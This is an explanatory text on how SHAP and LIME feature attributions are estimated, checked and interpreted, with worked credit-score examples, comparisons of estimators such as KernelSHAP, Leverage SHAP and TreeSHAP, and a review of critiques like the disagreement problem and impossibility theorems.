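Using a single background row per pass adds noise, but it usually gives a more accurate estimate for the same number of model calls. For the credit score, income's contribution in one such pass has a standard deviation of 18.5 points. Averaging over all 100 rows at every step would reduce that to 2.5, but the pass would need 100 times as many calls. Averaging 100 single-row passes takes the same number of calls and reduces the standard deviation to 1.85. With either method, the error falls with the square root of the number of passes, so halving it takes four times as many.

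It also helps to go through each order a second time in reverse. With v averaged over the background, any single order of the credit score's features and its reverse are enough to give the exact SHAP values. This works whenever v has no interactions of more than two features, because each joint bonus goes to one feature in the first direction and to the other in the second.

### Sampling coalitions

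KernelSHAP estimates all the SHAP values together, using the regression whose solution is the Shapley values. Covert and Lee describe it as follows:

1. Compute v for the empty and full coalitions.
2. Draw a coalition size s between 1 and M − 1, with probability proportional to 1/(s(M − s)), and then draw a random coalition of that size.
3. Compute v for the coalition, and repeat for n coalitions.
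4. Fit a linear model to the results by least squares, requiring the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average.

With ten features, 39% of the draws contain either one feature or nine, and only 7% contain five. These frequencies already reflect the Shapley kernel, so the regression gives every draw the same weight.

The constraint on the sum amounts to a correction of an ordinary regression. Write each coalition as a column z of ones and zeros. Let Â be the average of zzᵀ over the draws, and b̂ the average of z(v(z) − v(∅)). Without the constraint, the solution would be Â⁻¹b̂. With it, the solution is

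φ = Â⁻¹(b̂ − λ**1**), where λ = (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹b̂ − v(all) + v(∅)) / (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹**1**)

and **1** is a column of ones. For the credit score, with each of the six intermediate coalitions used once, Â has ½ on its diagonal and ⅙ everywhere else, and b̂ is (10, 8.33, 4.17). The unconstrained attributions are 16.5 for income, 11.5 for debt and −1 for the salary account. They add up to 27 instead of 30, so the correction adds 1 point to each, which gives the exact values. In a random sample some features appear together more often than others, so the correction differs slightly between features.

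### How quickly the error falls

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with LIME and an older form of Shapley sampling that estimates each feature separately. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For each number of model calls, they repeated the estimate 200 times and plotted the spread for one feature. KernelSHAP needed fewer calls than Shapley sampling for the same accuracy, especially with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. LIME's estimates could differ substantially from the SHAP values. This was useful early evidence, but it covered only one feature in each of two small trees and didn't show how many samples users would need for their own models.

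The fit is hard to analyse because Â and b̂ both come from the same random draws, so Covert and Lee derived a second version that uses the exact value of Â, which depends only on the number of features. Its estimates are unbiased (right on average), and their variance provably falls in proportion to 1/n. But on four datasets it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy. In their experiments, the original's bias was negligible and its variance also fell as 1/n, so they recommend it.

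They also suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below some fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values. To estimate the standard deviation for KernelSHAP, you can run several smaller batches, measure how much their results differ, and scale the variance down for the full sample. If the largest standard deviation is 4% of the gap after 1,000 samples, reaching 1% will take about 16,000 samples.

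The rule measures only the error from sampling coalitions. If the lender draws 100 background rows at random from a large set of applicants, their average score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The baseline may therefore be 38 or 42 instead of 40, and sampling more coalitions won't correct that error.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee's most useful improvement to KernelSHAP was to evaluate each sampled coalition's complement as well, meaning the set of features the coalition lacks. This reduced the number of samples needed for the same accuracy by a factor of nine on average. The reduction ranged from a factor of 2.5 on a breast-cancer dataset to nearly 14 on German credit data.

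The credit score example shows why pairing works. In the earlier hand calculation of the regression, the coalition of income alone and its complement, debt and the salary account, were enough to give income's exact SHAP value. A second pair gives debt's exact value, and the sum constraint then gives 0 for the account.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain in general why pairing helps in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function v is the sum of an odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2, where Sᶜ is the complement of S. The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, and it contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Pairing makes the regression fit the two parts separately, so the even part no longer adds error to the estimates.

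Interactions between two features affect the odd part only linearly. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP is therefore equivalent to fitting a model with all two-feature interactions. If v has no interactions among three or more features, 29 suitable pairs of coalitions are enough to compute exact SHAP values for 30 features. With the empty and full coalitions, this takes 60 values of v, or 6,000 model calls with 100 background rows.

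*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that paired estimates approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, which gives a theoretical basis for estimating their error. Another option is to never draw the same coalition twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) finds that this is about as accurate as the method in the R package shapr and allows error estimates designed for samples from a finite population.

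### Newer estimators

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row matters to a regression. Computing these scores normally means going through every row, which is impractical when M is large because there are 2^M coalitions. Musco and Witter prove that the score of a coalition S is 1/C(M, |S|), so all coalition sizes are equally likely to be drawn. With ten features, coalitions of one or nine features make up 22% of the draws, compared with 39% under KernelSHAP.

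Their method, Leverage SHAP, also uses pairing and avoids repeated coalitions. They tested it on models with known SHAP values, evaluating v ten times per feature. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the size of the true values, calculated as the square root of the average relative squared error they report.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
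|---|---|---|---|
| California | 17% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Adult | 24% | 10% | 6.4% |
| NHANES | 23% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Communities | 34% | 15% | 12% |

The library's version already pairs coalitions and avoids some repeats, and on most of these datasets those changes matter more than the new probabilities. Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP halves the squared error on average, so the typical error falls by about 30%.

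They also prove that a number of samples proportional to M log M, plus a term for the desired accuracy, is enough to bound the total squared error. The bound is looser when v is far from additive. It doesn't guarantee that each SHAP value will be within, say, 10% of its true value, and they note that guaranteeing such relative accuracy is NP-hard. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that sample sizes of order M log⁴ M for KernelSHAP and M log² M for Leverage SHAP are enough for the usual 1/n formula to describe the error well.

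Linear regression can only use the additive part of v. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) instead train boosted decision trees to predict v(S) from S. They compute the trees' exact Shapley values, estimate the Shapley values of the remaining errors from coalitions not used to train them, and add the two. Without the correction for these errors, any systematic error in the trees would stay in the explanation however many samples the user drew.

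With 40 values of v per feature, the typical error over eight datasets (again the square root of the reported average) was 1.2% for the tree-based method, Tree MSR, 2.1% for Leverage SHAP, 3.0% for KernelSHAP and 3.8% for permutation sampling. With small samples, the trees fit v poorly and Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP.

The test may also have favoured tree-based estimators, because the model being explained was a random forest for the larger datasets. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact SHAP values for neural networks on datasets where this had been infeasible, and used them to check the estimators. Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP, but Tree MSR's accuracy varied greatly between datasets.

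Fumagalli and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which uses boosted trees only to find important interactions. It samples coalitions in pairs, selects the strongest interactions that affect the odd part of v, and fits a regression on the single features and these interactions. They compared it with ten other estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight models, using about 100 values of v per feature. The table shows the squared error of three of the ten estimators as a multiple of OddSHAP's.

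| Model or dataset | Features | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Tree-based method of Witter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Vision transformer (images) | 16 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cancer | 30 | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| NHANES | 79 | 60 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Crime | 101 | 21 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, but the tree-based method was slightly more accurate on the two neural networks. OddSHAP has no advantage with fewer than ten samples per feature, because it then returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees. Its own computing time grows with the cube of the sample size, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of interactions for large samples.

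For most tabular datasets, the library's KernelSHAP with a few dozen samples per feature seems accurate enough to show which features matter most. An error of 3% is small compared with the effect of changing the background data. The newer methods are most worthwhile when each model call is slow or there are many features.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for decision trees and sums of trees in a fraction of a second by working through the leaves of each tree instead of the coalitions of features.

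Suppose a tree computes the credit score by asking about income and then debt. Compare the applicant, who has both a steady income and low debt, with a background row that has neither. To reach the leaf with the score of 40, an input needs a steady income and high debt, so income must come from the applicant and debt from the background row. In general, suppose a leaf needs p features from the applicant and q from the background row. If its score is w, it contributes

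- w · (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)! to each of the p features, and
- −w · p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)! to each of the q features.

The first fraction is the share of orders in which a given feature completes the set of p before any of the q arrives. The second is the share in which a given feature is the first of the q to arrive after that set is complete, which makes the leaf unreachable. The four leaves then contribute as follows:

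| Leaf | To income (A) | To debt (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt: 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Steady income, high debt: 40 | 20 | −20 |
| No steady income, low debt: 30 | −15 | 15 |
| No steady income, high debt: 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

These are the values found earlier for a comparison with such an applicant. Averaging over all background rows gives the marginal SHAP values, 17.5 and 12.5. For a sum of trees, the program adds the values from each tree.

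The amount of computation grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the background rows. For 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each and 100 background rows, there are 1.6 million leaf-row pairs, whether the table has 10 features or 30. The library calls this setting "interventional", and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a full proof of the method.

The other setting, "path-dependent", needs no background data. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. As it descends, it keeps a running total for each coalition size instead of handling each coalition separately. Its running time is proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the tree depth.

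People sometimes describe path-dependent values as conditional values, but the two can differ considerably. Suppose that 80% of applicants with a steady income have low debt, compared with 20% of the others, and that half of all applicants have a steady income. The average score is then 43, so there are 27 points to explain. Two trees can compute exactly the same score, one by asking about income first and the other by asking about debt first:

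| Value function | Income (A) | Debt (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Path-dependent, income asked first | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| Path-dependent, debt asked first | 10 | 17 |

In the income-first tree, the branch weights for debt depend on the applicant's income, but the weights for income don't depend on the applicant's debt. The other tree reverses this. The path-dependent value of income therefore doubles or halves between the two trees, even though their predictions are the same. This may explain why TreeSHAP was no better than KernelSHAP at approximating conditional values in simulations by Aas and colleagues. When features are dependent, the interventional setting seems easier to defend, because its value function doesn't depend on how training arranged the splits.

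Users can easily end up with the path-dependent setting by accident. According to SHAP's earlier documentation, the default was interventional if the user supplied background data and path-dependent otherwise. The current documentation lists the default as "auto", with no background data and with the model's raw output as the quantity to explain. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, is path-dependent by default. Seldon documents the path-dependent setting as a separate algorithm and tells users to explain the model's raw output with it. For boosted classifiers, that output is usually in log-odds. It is safest to choose the setting explicitly and report it.

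### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP quickly approximates SHAP values for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee built it on DeepLIFT, and both methods compare an input with a reference. Deep SHAP finds SHAP values for each small component of the network and divides them by the change in that component's input to get multipliers. It then uses the chain rule to combine the multipliers backwards from the output. This avoids running the network on thousands of coalitions.

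The chain rule treats the network as if it were linear between components, so Deep SHAP's values can be wrong even for a tiny network. For example, a network might add two inputs, subtract 3, and return the result, or 0 if the result is negative. For inputs of 3 and 1 and a reference of 0 and 0, the output is 1. Neither input alone raises the output above 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Deep SHAP divides the output in proportion to the inputs, which gives ¾ and ¼. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking that the values sum to the output wouldn't reveal the error.

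### What "model-agnostic" covers

SHAP values are defined for any function that returns a number, and permutation sampling and KernelSHAP can estimate them for any such function. The fast exact algorithms work only for particular classes of model because they rely on the structure of those models. Fumagalli and colleagues list such algorithms for linear models, trees, some graph neural networks and Gaussian processes.

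Van den Broeck and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. This is feasible for linear models and trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression, which puts it among counting problems with no known fast general algorithm. When features are dependent, the calculation can be hard even for very simple models.

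In logistic regression, the log-odds are linear, so the rule for linear models gives their SHAP values directly. There is no such shortcut for the probability. A simpler model, in which a lender approves anyone whose points reach a threshold, illustrates the difficulty. A feature's SHAP value then depends on how many coalitions reach the threshold only when that feature is added, and there is no known quick way to count them when the point values are arbitrary.

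These results describe the worst case, so they don't rule out exact values for a particular neural network, as *Verified SHAP* demonstrates, or good estimates from a modest sample. But software that offers exact values for every model must either be slow on some models or use a different definition of SHAP values.

### Explaining a language model

To apply SHAP to a language model, the user first has to choose the features, which can be tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads), sentences, or whole passages. Tokens give the most detail, but a single token often means little by itself. To find out which of several retrieved documents led to an answer, the user should treat each document as one feature.

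For text, SHAP can treat a word as absent by deleting it or by replacing it with a mask. Deleting "not" from "This is not bad" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Masking it leaves a gap, and the model may behave as if some word were there. A model trained to fill in masked words can handle the gap, but for many text generators a mask is an unfamiliar input. The two choices define different value functions, so their SHAP values can differ even when computed exactly.

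The output must also be a single number, which a sentiment classifier already provides. For generated text, a convenient choice is the log-probability of the model's original answer given only part of the prompt. Suppose the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and removing a passage lowers the second to 0.1. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.36 to 0.072, and its log-probability falls by 1.61. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so by linearity the SHAP values for the answer are the sums of the values for its tokens. The same model calls provide both. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the user can generate a new answer for each coalition and score its similarity to the original. This adds random noise and makes the explanation depend on the similarity score.

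Deletion and masking need no background rows, so each coalition takes one model call. But at 100 calls per token, a 500-token prompt still takes 50,000 calls, or about 14 hours at one call per second. Dividing the prompt into ten passages leaves 1,024 coalitions, which take about 17 minutes at the same rate and give exact Shapley values for the passages.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the accuracy of SHAP estimates on short texts, using DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of 14-token excerpts from film reviews. They replaced absent tokens with a baseline and computed v for all 16,384 coalitions to get the true values. With 1,440 calls, the typical error per token, in units of the model's output, was about 0.025 for permutation sampling, 0.009 for Leverage SHAP and 0.007 for OddSHAP.

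A method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features was among the most accurate on several tree models, but on DistilBERT its squared error was more than twice that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among that many features are negligible in the tree models but substantial in the neural networks. Good results on tabular data are therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on text. For a new language task, it is worth first checking the estimator against exact values computed for a few prompts with about ten features.

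## Checking a local explanation and drawing conclusions from it

Even exact SHAP values can mislead someone who uses them to answer the wrong question, and LIME's weights also depend on random sampling and the choice of kernel. Before drawing conclusions from an explanation, a user can run four checks, starting with the easiest.

### Repeat the explanation with new random seeds

LIME draws altered copies at random and KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random, so running either again with a different seed gives slightly different numbers. Ten runs are usually enough to see how much the numbers vary. The check fails if important features change sign or rank. Suppose two words have average LIME weights of 0.30 and 0.28, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. If the weights vary independently, their order will reverse in about 39% of runs. Both words clearly count in favour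 of the prediction, but the user can't tell which counts more.

The credit score passes easily. If LIME used random masks at σ = 1 instead of all eight, the weight of steady income would have a standard deviation of about 1 point with 100 copies and 0.13 points with 5,000, while income leads debt by 10 points. Explanations of larger models can be less stable. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) cites several studies that criticise LIME for giving different explanations of the same prediction in different runs.

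If the check fails, more samples are needed. Fixing the seed makes the explanation reproducible but only hides the variation. An exact algorithm such as TreeSHAP always passes, even with badly chosen background data.

### Vary the kernel width or the background data

One way to check a LIME explanation is to halve and double the kernel width and, for tabular data, to try different bins. If a feature's sign flips, it is clearer to describe the cases separately, as in "Steady income adds 20 points with high debt and 40 with low debt".

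The first check on a SHAP explanation is to draw another background sample from the same population. If the ranking changes, the sample is too small. The next check is to try another comparison group that a reader might reasonably have in mind. A change here is not an error, but it means the explanation holds only for the stated comparison.

### Measure the error on fresh altered inputs

LIME's R² usually measures how well the surrogate fits the same altered copies used to build it. With 30 features and 31 copies, a linear surrogate without a penalty can usually match every copy exactly, giving an R² of 1 even if it predicts other copies badly. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, recommend holding some of the altered copies back for testing, as is standard in machine learning. They know of no LIME implementation that does this.

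You can run the check by drawing and weighting new copies in the same way, then comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's. If the error is much larger on the new copies than on the original ones, LIME needs more copies or fewer features. If it is large on both, a linear surrogate can't describe the model in this neighbourhood.

The average error can be small even when the error on a particular input is large. The table compares the credit score with three of the surrogates LIME fitted for the applicant with both a steady income and low debt.

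| Applicant has | Score | Very wide kernel | σ = 1 | Very narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 65 | 68.6 | 70 |
| Steady income only | 40 | 45 | 43.9 | 40 |
| Low debt only | 30 | 35 | 33.9 | 30 |
| Neither | 20 | 15 | 9.3 | 0 |

At σ = 1, R² is 0.96, but the surrogate's prediction is almost 11 points too low for an applicant with neither advantage. Anyone using the weights to predict the effect of a specific change should also run the model on that change.

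SHAP's constant and feature values always add up to the prediction, so checking that sum is a poor test of how well they describe the model. A better test is to add the constant to the values for only some of the features and compare the total with v for those features. With income alone, the total is 40 + 17.5 = 57.5, while v is 55. The gap of 2.5 points reflects an interaction between income and debt, not a mistake in the SHAP values. It is also how far off a reader would be if they used the attribution as a formula.

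### Compare methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

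Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features in two explanations. Suppose one method's top three are income (+), debt (+) and age (−), and another's are debt (+), income (+) and age (+). The lists contain the same features, so feature agreement is 1. Only age has the same position in both, so rank agreement is ⅓. Two features have the same sign, so sign agreement is ⅔. No feature matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one using a rank correlation and the other using the share of feature pairs in the same order.

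They applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how quickly the model's output changes with each input. The models included neural networks, tree ensembles and logistic regression, and the data covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For methods that rely on random sampling, they either ran the method until the results settled or used far more samples than usual, so sampling noise can't account for most of the disagreement.

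- On the defendant data, which had seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several of the predictions of a neural network. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, with 20 features.
- On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. For two of the gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the rank correlation across pixels was 0.001.

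Feature agreement was relatively high on the defendant data, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two randomly chosen lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. The low scores for word order are more informative, although methods have more chances to differ on a long list.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For example, in the linear model f = 10x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 5, the slopes are 10 and 1, so a gradient ranks x₁ first. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 1 and 5, which ranks x₂ first. Both descriptions are correct. This difference probably explains why, on tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, but not with methods that multiply slopes by inputs. On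 the photographs, in contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP used the same patches.

In a follow-up survey, practitioners compared pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on when they disagreed. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, but that doesn't show it was right. It is better to check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, the same meaning of "absent" and the same comparison group. If they still disagree about a feature, the next step is to run the model with that feature changed.

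*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. This may help if the training makes the model simpler near the inputs that people want explained. But agreement alone doesn't show that an explanation is right, since several methods can have the same flaw.

### Why good approximations can disagree

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, can all be described as choosing a simple model g that minimizes the average of

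ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

over random changes ξ to the input x₀. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f. The methods differ in this loss and in the distribution of ξ, which defines the neighbourhood. LIME switches features off according to its exponential kernel, and KernelSHAP does so according to the Shapley kernel. A plain gradient uses tiny changes around x₀. Integrated gradients uses points on a straight line between a reference and the input.

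Their "no free lunch" theorem is that if an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). Here d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs.

For the credit score, d is 5 points if ℓ is the absolute error. Adding the scores for "both" and "neither" and subtracting the other two gives 70 + 20 − 40 − 30 = 20. The same calculation gives 0 for any linear surrogate, so its four absolute errors must total at least 20, and at least one must be 5 points or more. The surrogate from the very wide kernel achieves this minimum but is wrong by 5 points for every applicant. The surrogate from the very narrow kernel is exactly right for three of the four applicants and wrong by 20 points for the fourth. Which explanation is better depends on which applicants matter to the user.

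If f is linear, d is 0 and the theorem imposes no constraint. One surrogate can then fit every neighbourhood, so methods with different neighbourhoods don't have to disagree. Han and colleagues suggest using this case as a test and preferring methods that can exactly recover a model as simple as the surrogate. This rules out some bad choices, but it can't determine the right neighbourhood for a complex model.

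### How local each method is

Despite the name "local explanation", LIME's default procedure for tables and SHAP both use the model's behaviour away from the input as well as near it.

Suppose another lender scores tenants on how long they have lived at their address and homeowners on their savings. Each of these two features is worth between −10 and 10 points and averages 0. Half of the applicants are tenants, and tenancy, length of residence and savings are independent. One tenant's length of residence is worth 2 points, and their savings would be worth 8 if they were a homeowner, so they score 2. The SHAP values are 1.5 for residence, 2 for savings and −1.5 for being a tenant.

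Savings gets the largest positive value, although changing it would make no difference to this tenant's score. If savings joins the coalition before tenancy, the applicant still has a 50% chance of being a homeowner, so savings adds 4 points to the expected score. If it joins afterwards, it adds nothing, so its value is the average of the two, 2 points.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result. Their theorem assumes independent features, exact SHAP values and a model that divides the input space into boxes, with a linear formula in each. A feature can then have a nonzero SHAP value even if it doesn't define the boundary of any box and its coefficient is zero in the box that contains the input. They call such a feature "globally irrelevant", which is misleading because savings fits the description but determines every homeowner's score.

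The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with SHAP's dummy property. If a feature has a coefficient of zero in every box and doesn't affect the boundaries, it never changes v, and the paper's formula gives it 0. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that SHAP and LIME credit features that neither influence the output nor correlate with features that do. For SHAP, the theorem supports this only if "influence" means influence in the input's own box.

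They also tested both methods on artificial models in which one feature switches between two formulas, and counted how many of the active features each method ranked at the top. In the simplest model, the output is x₁ + x₂ or x₃ + x₄, depending on the switch. SHAP ranked 41% of the active features at the top, and LIME 53%. The effect in the theorem is too small to explain SHAP's result. In this model, an active feature's SHAP value is ¾ of its own value and an inactive feature's is ¼. If the ranking leaves out the switch, as they describe, exact SHAP values should put about 80% of the active features at the top. The experiment therefore seems to exaggerate SHAP's locality problem, although the problem is real.

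Their alternative, R-LOCO, finds groups of inputs for which the same features matter:

1. Train one model with all features, and one more without each feature in turn.
2. For each row of data, record how much worse the prediction is without each feature.
3. Cluster the rows by these losses.
4. Explain a new input by the average losses in the nearest cluster.

R-LOCO found 97% of the active features in the simplest of three models and 67% in the most complicated. It depends on good clusters. For the model that returns x₂ or −x₂ depending on the sign of x₁, the squared losses are the same in both regions, so clustering can't separate the regions. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed errors to fix this.

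Unlike SHAP, R-LOCO also measures how much a feature helps accuracy in a region, and everyone in the region gets the same explanation. To explain why this tenant scored 2, a user could keep SHAP and use only tenants as background data. SHAP then gives residence 2 points and savings 0.

### A SHAP value is not advice

The bonus in the credit score, g = 20AB, averages 5 points. An applicant with neither a steady income nor low debt gets no bonus, which leaves −5 points to divide between the two features. Learning that either feature is absent lowers the expected bonus to 0, and learning about the other then changes nothing. Each feature's share of the bonus is therefore the average over the two orders, (−5 + 0)/2 = −2.5.

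Changing either feature alone leaves the applicant's bonus at 0, so a steady income by itself would not add the 2.5 points a reader might expect. Changing both features raises the bonus to 20. The SHAP values correctly divide the gap from the average, but they don't measure the effect of any change this applicant could make.

The sign of a SHAP value can also mislead about whether increasing a feature would raise the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, gives the example f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0. For a person with x = 1 the output is 2, so x has a SHAP value of +2. But 2 is the highest possible output, so any change to x will lower it.

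### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem extends beyond contrived formulas. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, but not LIME.

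The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in a range around the input, and the background includes values beyond the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A model with one feature shows why attributions can then fail. Suppose the score depends only on income, this applicant scores 60, the background scores average 50, and everyone in the background has a very different income. Completeness fixes income's SHAP value at +10, whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's own income.

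Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to any pair of behaviours near the input. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions alone to decide whether the score is rising or falling. The rule's guaranteed success rate for rising models is its rate for the least favourable one, and its guaranteed rate for falling models is defined the same way. These two rates can't add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin guarantees 50% for each, so no rule based on SHAP values can offer a better guarantee than random guessing.

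This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that SHAP values are usually no better than a coin toss. But failures aren't confined to rare models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of formulas, axⁿ − x with a random a, and a suitable background, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 in a quarter to a half of cases.

They also trained neural networks on five tables and three sets of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing or decreasing a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output more, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

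The comparison favours LIME and gradients because the questions concern small changes, whereas SHAP compares the input with the whole background. The version of LIME tested was also more local than the package's default for tables, because it sampled from a narrow normal distribution around the input. The results are still a serious warning because people use SHAP values to answer these questions.

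Several tasks remain possible. For a linear model, attributions reveal the direction of each effect once the user accounts for whether the feature is above or below its average. For extremely small changes, the gradient gives the answer directly. For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user is looking for a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a sensitive feature with a probability of at least

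1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

after n model runs. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for 90%. The number of runs grows quickly if several features can change together.

The theorem also doesn't affect the question that SHAP answers by definition, which is how to divide the gap between this prediction and the average. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A single local explanation reveals something about a model's decisions only if the user also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The checks above can provide some evidence of simplicity or stability, but they can't prove either.

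### Other critiques of Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are a poor general measure of importance under either value function. Besides the problems with redundant features and unrealistic inputs described earlier, they point out that the division of credit can be uninformative even when the features are independent.

For example, suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each average 0. For the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1, and SHAP assigns ⅓ to each feature. But increasing the last feature by 0.1 doubles the output, while increasing the first by 0.1 raises it by only 1%. The equal split makes sense as an explanation of the prediction, because the expected output stays at 0 until all three values are known, but it doesn't help someone decide which feature to change.

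They also compare SHAP with the way people explain things to each other, which is usually by saying why one outcome happened instead of another. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which is sometimes an outcome that no real case has. If the lender approves only applicants who score at least 60, the average decision is a 25% approval, which nobody receives. A comparison with an actual group of refused applicants would avoid this, but it still wouldn't tell an applicant what to do, because a SHAP value averages a feature's effects in many coalitions.

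Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use. They conclude that Shapley values may suggest what to investigate but don't directly answer practical questions, such as whether a model is biased. This seems right as a warning about general use, although SHAP still answers a narrower question.

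Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticize SHAP values using a logical definition of relevance. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class whatever the other features are. A set is minimal if removing any value would lose the guarantee. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero SHAP value and that a relevant one can have a SHAP value of 0.

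The example has three yes/no features, and every combination is equally likely. The classifier returns x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. The last column shows a possible fix, explained below.

| Input | Output | Sets that guarantee the output | SHAP values | Shapley values with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | x₁ and x₂ | −¼, −⅜, ⅛ | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | x₁ and x₂, or x₂ and x₃ | 0, ⅜, ⅛ | ⅙, ⅔, ⅙ |

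For the input 1, 0, 1, the classifier doesn't use x₃, but x₃ has a SHAP value of ⅛ because knowing that x₃ is 1 raises the expected output as long as x₁ is unknown. The example of the tenant's savings shows the same effect. For the input 1, 1, 1, x₁ has a SHAP value of 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

Huang and Marques-Silva call such values misleading. The values do mislead a reader who takes them as a ranking of which features guarantee the decision. But SHAP compares an output with an average, so its values can be calculated correctly and still disagree with a definition based on guarantees, as they do in this example.

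The Shapley value can answer their question if v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. A feature that is irrelevant in their sense never changes this v, so it gets 0. A relevant feature sometimes raises v and never lowers it, so it gets a positive value. The last column of the table shows the results.

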